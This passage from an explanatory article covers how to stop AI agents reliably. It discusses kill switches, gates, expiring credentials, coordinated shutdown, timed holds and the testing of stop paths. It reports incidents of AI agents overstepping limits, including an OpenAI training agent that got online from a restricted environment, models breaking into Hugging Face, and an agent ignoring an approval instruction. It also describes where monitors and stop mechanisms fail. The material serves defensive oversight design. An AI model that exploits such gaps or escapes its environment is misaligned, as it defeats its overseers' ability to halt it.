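The shop's gate in the earlier example could delay a stop because the operator's order had to pass the same checks as a refund. SoundGate instead checks the agent's actions, and the stop order makes those checks stricter. A gate can therefore enforce a stop or obstruct one, depending on whether it checks the agent's actions or the stop order.

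If a fail-closed gate of this kind breaks, the agent can't act, but a broken gate that checks stop orders can leave the agent running. SoundGate can also write each cancellation to disk before confirming it, so a cancelled run stays cancelled if the gate crashes and restarts. If the gate is down when the operator sends her order, she needs to send it again, or the agent may resume its refunds when the gate comes back.

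The kill switch in Oswal and Cadeddu's gate, described earlier, works on the same principle. The alternative they describe is to stop renewing the agent's credentials, which expire after a few minutes. If the refund agent had just received a five-minute credential, it could pay out about five more refunds, or $2,250, before the stop took effect. With the kill switch, the gate refuses the next refund. The gate checks the switch on every request, so the check has to be very fast. A single stored value, "stopped" or "running", is enough, and reading it requires no judgment.

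Both designs work only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer connects a new payment tool directly to the bank, the tool will keep paying after a stop, and nobody may notice the mistake until then. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block every network connection from the agent's tools except the one to the gate. The new tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, so the developer can find the mistake before anyone needs to stop the agent. Tools that change files or pass data to other programs on the same computer need separate restrictions.

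Neither gate can recall a refund that it has already released.

### Cutting credentials, network or power

If the program or the gate doesn't respond, the operator can take away something the agent needs, such as its process. Killing the process is more effective than cancelling the run, because worker threads belong to the process and end with it. Yue finally stopped OpenClaw this way, which she could do because it ran on one computer she could reach. But a company's agent may run on rented servers in another country, so the operator will need to know which ones and have permission to shut them down.

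A killed agent may start running again, because companies often set up their servers to restart any program that crashes, and the server may treat a killed agent as a crashed one. The operator should therefore have a single command that both kills the agent and turns off the automatic restart, so that there is no second step to remember.

Cancelling the agent's credentials works even if nobody knows where the agent is running. But the bank or another service may accept an open session until it expires, without checking the credentials again. If the service offers a way to close the agent's sessions, the operator can use it to avoid waiting.

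Disconnecting the agent from the network stops it from sending new requests, including on sessions that are still open. It may also cut off the operator's view of what the agent is doing. Neither disconnecting the agent nor killing its process affects work that another computer has already accepted. If the refund agent has uploaded a file of 300 refunds for the bank to process overnight, someone has to ask the bank to cancel them.

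### Work that outlives the agent

An agent can also leave work behind on the company's own systems. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the manual for a smaller agent project, warns that its stop phrases work only through message channels and don't reach scheduled jobs or tasks that another website triggers. Switching off the computer may only postpone such a job. Willison (2026) noted in February that Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, skips a scheduled task if the user's computer is asleep or the app is closed, then runs it automatically when the computer wakes or the app opens. A user who closed the app to stop a harmful task could therefore start it again by reopening the app.

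The refund agent could leave several things running or waiting.

| What the agent left behind | What could happen after the stop | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A job that retries failed refunds at 2 a.m. | The job pays out more wrong refunds overnight | Cancel the schedule |
| A sub-agent that emails customers | It keeps promising refunds | Stop it and revoke its access |
| A saved note containing the misread returns policy | A restarted agent repeats the mistake | Correct or delete the note |
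| A program that launches a new copy if the agent goes silent | The refunds begin again | Disable the program |

*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown to deal with such leftovers. The procedure is designed for agents under test, but a business could use the same steps. The paper includes no experimental results for it.

1. While the agents work, the system records every task that each one starts, schedules or delegates, and the permissions involved. The agents can't edit these records.
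2. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the records to find all related work, and cancels whatever is running or waiting.
3. The controller revokes the agents' access and disables any schedules, saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work.
4. A separate program checks for processes still running, tasks still waiting and permissions still in force.

If the situation is urgent, the controller should stop tasks at once using the records it has, then run the final check to catch anything it missed. If the records are incomplete, it may have to stop unrelated tasks as well, which for the shop would usually be better than leaving one refund job running.

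One part of the procedure could delay a stop. If a program is waiting for the agent to go silent, as in the table's last row, the design requires the controller to disable that program before stopping the agent. This is an interlock, with the usual weakness that the agent keeps working if the controller can't reach the waiting program.

A gate that checks effects offers a way around this. The operator could first have the gate refuse all refunds from the agent and anything it has started. That would take effect immediately, and the controller could then look for waiting programs before ending the agent's process. If the controller missed one, a new copy of the agent would start but couldn't pay anyone.

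This requires the gate to identify related work. SoundGate cancels one run at a time, so cancelling the original run won't stop a sub-agent or new copy that has its own run identity. The shop could solve this by labelling each run with the identity of the run that started it, or by letting the operator cancel a whole category of action, such as refunds.

After a coordinated shutdown, the shop would still have to recover the mistaken refunds from customers. It should also review the agent's saved notes and settings before restarting it. If Yue had restarted her agent on the same enormous inbox with the same typed instruction to wait for approval, the program might have dropped the instruction again.

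## Ways to check a stop without holding it up

A gate on effects, such as Khan's, can block an agent's next action as soon as someone cancels the run. The company that owns the gate still has to decide whether to check the cancellation first.

### What a check saves and what it costs

Suppose a payments company is considering a risk check on orders to stop its agent, which handles far more money than the shop's agent. Seven invented numbers are enough to work out whether the check would be worth adding.

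| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an ordered stop is needed | 0.3 |
| r | Share of needless stops that the check catches | 0.9 |
| C | Cost of a needless stop | $10,000 |
| m | Chance that the check refuses a needed stop | 0.02 |
| L | Loss when the check refuses a needed stop | $1,000,000 |
| H | Harm per second while a needed stop waits | $500 |
| d | Delay in seconds | 60 |

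A share 1 − p of the orders are needless. The check catches a share r of those and saves C each time, so on average it saves (1 − p)rC per order. If an order is needed, the check refuses it with probability m, and the company loses L. Otherwise the order goes through d seconds late, which costs Hd. The check pays only if

(1 − p)rC > p(mL + (1 − m)Hd)

The left side is 0.7 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $6,300. The right side is 0.3 × (0.02 × $1,000,000 + 0.98 × $500 × 60) = $14,820. The check would cost the company about $8,500 per stop order on average, even though 70% of the orders are needless and the check catches 90% of those.

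With no delay, the right side falls to $6,000 and the check gains $300 per order. A delay of just over two seconds cancels that gain. Making the slow check more accurate wouldn't make it worthwhile, because even if it never refused a needed stop, its delay would still cost $9,000 per order.

A signature check does much better, although it catches far fewer needless stops. Suppose one needless order in five is forged and the check refuses one genuine order in 10,000.

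| Check | Needless stops caught | Needed stops refused | Delay | Average saving | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk check | 90% | 2% | 60 seconds | $6,300 | $14,820 |
| Instant risk check | 90% | 2% | None | $6,300 | $6,000 |
| Signature check | 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 seconds | $1,400 | $32 |

The signature check also makes a later risk check less worthwhile. Out of 100 orders, it removes 14 forged ones and leaves 86, of which 30 are needed, so p is now about 0.35. Even the instant risk check then loses money, because it saves about $5,900 per order and costs about $7,000.

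These results depend on figures that a company may not know well. It can estimate C from past interruptions, but it may have to guess L if its agent has never caused a disaster. It might also measure m on quiet days, when the check works better than it would in an emergency. Both errors are more likely to overstate the check's value than to understate it.

### How many channels should have to agree

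Engineers who design automatic shutdowns make a similar trade-off when they decide how many channels must signal a problem before a plant stops. A channel is a complete route to a stop order, such as a sensor and its wiring, or a person with a button. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each one misses a needed stop with probability 0.01 and calls for a needless stop with probability 0.05.

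| Arrangement | Chance of a missed stop | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0073 |

If either of two channels can stop the plant, a needed stop fails only when both miss the problem. If each misses independently with probability 0.01, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But needless stops nearly double, because either channel can cause one. Requiring both channels to agree makes needless stops rarer but nearly doubles missed ones. Requiring any two of three to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel, which is why engineers often pay for a third sensor.

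If a gate has to approve the operator's stop order, the system stops only when she gives the order and the gate approves it. The gate can block her order, but it can't stop anything she has failed to notice. If it is as reliable as she is, it nearly doubles the number of missed stops. Requiring a second person's signature has the same effect.

The shop could instead let the operator stop the agent alone, and also let two automatic monitors stop it if they agree. The shop would then miss a necessary stop only if the operator missed the problem and the monitors failed to agree, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.0199, or about 0.0002. The chance of a needless stop would rise only from 5% to about 5.2%.

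These figures get worse if the channels share a cause of failure, as at Salem, where both of the reactor's breakers stuck. If one failure in ten affects every channel at once, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011 when either of two channels can trigger the stop, and from 0.0003 to about 0.0012 when any two of three can. When both channels must agree, shared causes barely change the number of missed stops but nearly triple the number of needless stops, because one misleading reading can trigger both channels.

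Repeating the same automatic check is a poor substitute for a second channel. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. If it had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack in each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. Instead, it tended to miss the same attacks repeatedly. A person watching the bank account would at least tend to miss different things.

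### A separate path for the stop

A company can keep stop orders out of the agent's queue by giving them their own path. In November 2026, OpenAI announced such a path for the models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how it works.

1. A monitor that finds a serious problem sends the job's identity to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
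2. When the job next asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses, so the model produces nothing more.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. Shortening the cache's lifetime would speed up the stop but make the research more sensitive to brief faults in Control Room. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. In 35 seconds, the refund agent would usually issue at most one more refund.

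If Control Room breaks, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service returns. A failure in the stop system therefore stops the work, just as a cut cable in a refinery's shutdown system stops the refinery.

The drawback is that one fault can halt every project at once. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that, but a hospital could not if the fault silenced its overnight alarms. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that OpenAI's customers use a different, more centralized setup with its own way to take a model offline.

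Control Room also acts only on the model. If the model has already started a program that copies files, blocking the model's further output won't stop the copying. The company needs a second control for that, such as cutting the program's network access.

Some researchers would put the same kind of expiring permission into hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security to make AI chips that work only with a valid licence. A chip whose licence ran out would stop without an order. This would be hard to do with chips already in use, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

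### Stop first and review afterwards

With a separate path in place, a company can carry out every authenticated stop immediately and review whether it was justified while the agent is idle. The company then has to decide only whether to restart the agent. In the formula, d and m both fall to almost zero, but the company bears the full loss from each needless stop.

Restarting faster can reduce that cost. Suppose the payments company loses $10,000 when a needless stop takes its agent down for an hour. If it can review the order and restart the agent in half an hour, it saves $5,000 on each needless order. Since 70% of orders are needless, the saving averages $3,500 per order, compared with $300 from the instant risk check.

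According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, when its automatic monitor blocks a request from a program built on OpenAI's models, the program should send no further actions for the affected conversation and keep the relevant records so that a reviewer can examine them afterwards. It should also not retry automatically, because a program that treats the block as a passing network error might get through on its second attempt and resume the harmful work.

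Developers can also ask for alerts, but OpenAI warns that this does not turn on automatic stopping.

Reviewing a stop afterwards works badly if the stop does lasting harm, as shutting down an aircraft engine near the ground would. The review can also become a formality, because everyone whose work has stopped wants the reviewer to hurry. At Salem, the staff restarted the reactor a day after the first failure without noticing that anything had failed. The reviewer should have to find a reason for the stop before restarting the agent, and restarting should take a separate command, as on a factory machine.

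An attacker with a stolen key could also stop the agent every time it restarted. The company should then replace the key and keep accepting stops without approval, because requiring approval for every stop would let the attacker slow down real ones.

### A hold that expires into a stop

Some alarms are too unreliable to justify stopping valuable work immediately. A company can allow a short investigation and stop the work if nobody clears the alarm in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's research. If monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

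If a stop has to pass through an ordinary approval gate, the agent keeps running until someone approves the stop. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent should pause if no one responds, so a sleeping engineer or an inconclusive investigation doesn't prevent the pause. The person who wants the work to continue has to produce the evidence for continuing.

The rule applies to alarms from a monitor. OpenAI's monitor examines the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automatic investigators. A monitor that checks every token will raise some false alarms, and somebody has to sort through them. An operator who orders a stop has already looked at the evidence, so delaying her order by another 30 minutes would be much harder to justify.

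Thirty minutes may also be too long. The shop's limit of $1,800 in losses would allow only four minutes. At $500 a second, a 30-minute hold costs the payments company $900,000, almost as much as refusing the stop. OpenAI has a separate 30-minute target for raising the alert after its monitoring detects something worrying, so a pause could come an hour after the detection even if everyone met both targets.

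That may be soon enough for slower problems. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face.

A hold also needs a mechanism that reliably carries out the stop when the hold expires. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

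| Time from the agent's first successful connection | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring raised an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledged it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff ended the training run by hand |

The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. If the alert was one of the most serious, the 30-minute rule required a pause about two hours before staff ended the run.

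In many paging systems, acknowledging an alert keeps it from escalating to anyone else. That is sensible for a slow website, but dangerous when a shutdown is on a timed hold. Acknowledgement should leave the countdown running, and only a recorded finding that the alarm was false should cancel it. When the countdown ends, the stop should happen without further human action. A permission that lapses after 30 minutes unless someone renews it would meet both conditions. Axios reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

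### A wind-down with a deadline

A company can also give an agent a fixed time to wind down and then cut it off, as in a category 1 stop on a factory machine. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, normally stops a program this way. It first sends a SIGTERM signal, which lets the program shut down cleanly. If the program is still running after 30 seconds, the default limit, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL, which the program can't ignore, without assessing whether it needs more time.

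The deadline protects the stop only if it is short and the agent can't extend it. Developers can raise the Kubernetes limit, and for some long-running jobs they have a reason to. But a refund agent with an hour to wind down could keep working for that hour. The shop could set its limit from past records. If 99% of database edits finish within two seconds, five seconds is generous, and most edits that take longer are probably stuck.

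The clock has to run outside the agent, since a frozen agent can't cut itself off. The order to stop also has to reach the right computer. If a Kubernetes server loses its connection to the central controller, the controller may record that it is ending a program while the program keeps running on that server. A permission that expires unless the agent renews it would stop the agent in that case too.

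### From throttling to termination

An operator who can only shut everything down may wait for better evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would be expensive. With milder options, she can act sooner. Experts from AI companies, governments and universities met in Singapore in May 2026, and their work on managing agents includes interruptibility as one of ten principles. That principle covers responses from slowing an agent down to terminating it.

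For the refund agent, the options might look like this.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Wrong refunds that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle to one refund every ten minutes | Everything, but refunds are slow | $45 a minute |
| Block refunds | Answer complaints and edit records | None |
| Suspend its credentials | Think, but change nothing outside its own process | None |
| Terminate it and cancel its scheduled jobs | Nothing | None |

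Throttling gives the operator more time to check her suspicion, extending the shop's four-minute limit to forty minutes. This is better than holding the stop order for a merits check, because throttling reduces the harm by 90% while she investigates. If the throttle proves needless, the only effect is that some customers wait longer.

Throttling is less useful when a single action can do most of the damage. An agent can delete a database with one command, so limiting it to one command every ten minutes may not prevent the deletion.

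The operator also has to choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a kill switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, according to Axios. The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a similar range for physical equipment, where an operator could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader stops cause more disruption, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several of them at once.

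Looking for the least disruptive stop that will work can cause a delay. If the operator has to try throttling, blocking and suspension for five minutes each, she has to wait 15 minutes before she can terminate the agent. She should be able to go straight to termination.

She also needs to know whether the response worked, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the questions to settle when someone orders a stop. The shop could watch the payments leaving its bank account and move automatically to the next response if any wrong refund appears after the block. The agent's report that it has stopped would be weaker evidence, because the agent could be mistaken or another program could be sending the money.

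### How financial markets treat a cancelled order

Financial regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, so regulators want each order checked, but the checks mustn't block a firm from withdrawing its orders.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, treat placing an order differently from cancelling one. Before an order reaches the market, the firm has to check the order's price, value and volume against limits. If the checks block an order that the firm still wants to place, it may go ahead only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades.

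The rules also require trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. This separate way to cancel orders still works if the firm's own computers have failed.

Cancelling an order is usually safer than placing one because an unexecuted order hasn't yet committed anyone to a trade. But if a bank has bought shares and is waiting to sell a related contract to limit its risk, cancelling that sale leaves it exposed to that risk. The European rules partly deal with this in advance by requiring that firms be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly market conditions.

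One required control, a limit on how many messages a firm sends to a venue, could slow down a stop because it counts cancellations as well as new orders. A firm with 5,000 open orders and a limit of 100 messages a second would need 50 seconds to cancel them individually. A single command that cancels every order avoids this delay.

A slow stop can be expensive. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made the system of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, send more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or about $170,000 per second. Knight's technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the fault on those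 servers too.

A stop for a trading program has to cancel its open orders and block new ones. Cancelling Knight's open orders alone would not have been enough, because the system would have sent more. Similarly, the shop has to cancel a scheduled refund job and stop the agent that created it.

### The kill switch that caused an outage

A stop path that nobody has tried in the relevant conditions may fail or cause damage itself. For example, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that it traces to a kill switch (Cloudflare, 2025).

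To protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, the company began gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect more of each web request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers' traffic, so engineers turned it off with the kill switch.

The firewall works through a list of rules, each with an action such as "block" or "log". One action, "execute", runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool used this action. Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. The company had used the switch several times before on rules that were causing problems, but never on an "execute" rule.

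The software correctly skipped the second list. A later step then tried to collect that list's results, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had been in the code for years. Affected websites returned error messages to almost every visitor.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The kill switch starts to take effect |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead the company to declare an incident |
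| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Traffic recovers |

The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but there was no emergency here, and the fault spread to the whole network before anyone could react. Engineers could have turned off the testing tool on a few servers first.

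Undoing the change took much longer than making it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, admits that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, both in this outage and in a longer one on 18 November. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed. In November, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots stopped working. The login page used that test, so legitimate customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their own controls.

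### What Cloudflare changed, and how to test a stop

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the repairs, which the company had finished by May 2026. Most internal configuration changes now reach the network in stages. A new system called Snapstone monitors each stage for faults and automatically reverses the change if it detects one. It can handle settings like the one that caused the December outage. If a service can't read new settings, it now uses the last working ones where possible.

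Cloudflare also built backup ways for staff to prove they are authorised to use 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and those covered few tools. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 employees practised using the new routes. Staff must still prove their authority, but the check no longer depends on a single login system.

The staged releases would probably have limited the December outage to a small part of the network, but they would be a bad way to deliver an urgent stop. If a harmful rule were running on every server and the kill switch went first to 1% of them, the other 99% would keep running the rule while engineers waited for the results. A company can instead test the switch in stages beforehand, on each kind of rule it might have to stop, and then use it everywhere at once in an emergency. Routine changes can still go through the slower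 system.

Cloudflare had used the switch successfully before, but never on an "execute" rule, so those successes showed little about how it would handle one. Testing the refund agent only when it is idle could miss a similar gap. The shop should also try stopping it halfway through an edit, while it waits for the bank, and while it runs a sub-agent. It should test stops with the gate switched off, and with the night clerk giving the order.

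Stop paths can also break without anyone noticing, so the shop has to repeat the tests. Suppose the path fails once every ten years on average, and only a test reveals the fault. With a yearly test, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, and the path is broken about 5% of the time. A weekly test reduces that to about 0.1%. Oswal and Cadeddu's verifier checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The first weekly test would have revealed the fault if it had included a deliberately bad record.

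Even regular testing leaves some doubt. If the shop stopped its agent successfully every week for a year, it could be 95% confident only that the stop worked at least 94% of the time. To show 99% with the same confidence, it would need 299 successes in a row. The shop can run most of those tests on a copy of the agent with a fake bank account, then stop the real one a few times on quiet mornings to find faults that the copy doesn't share.
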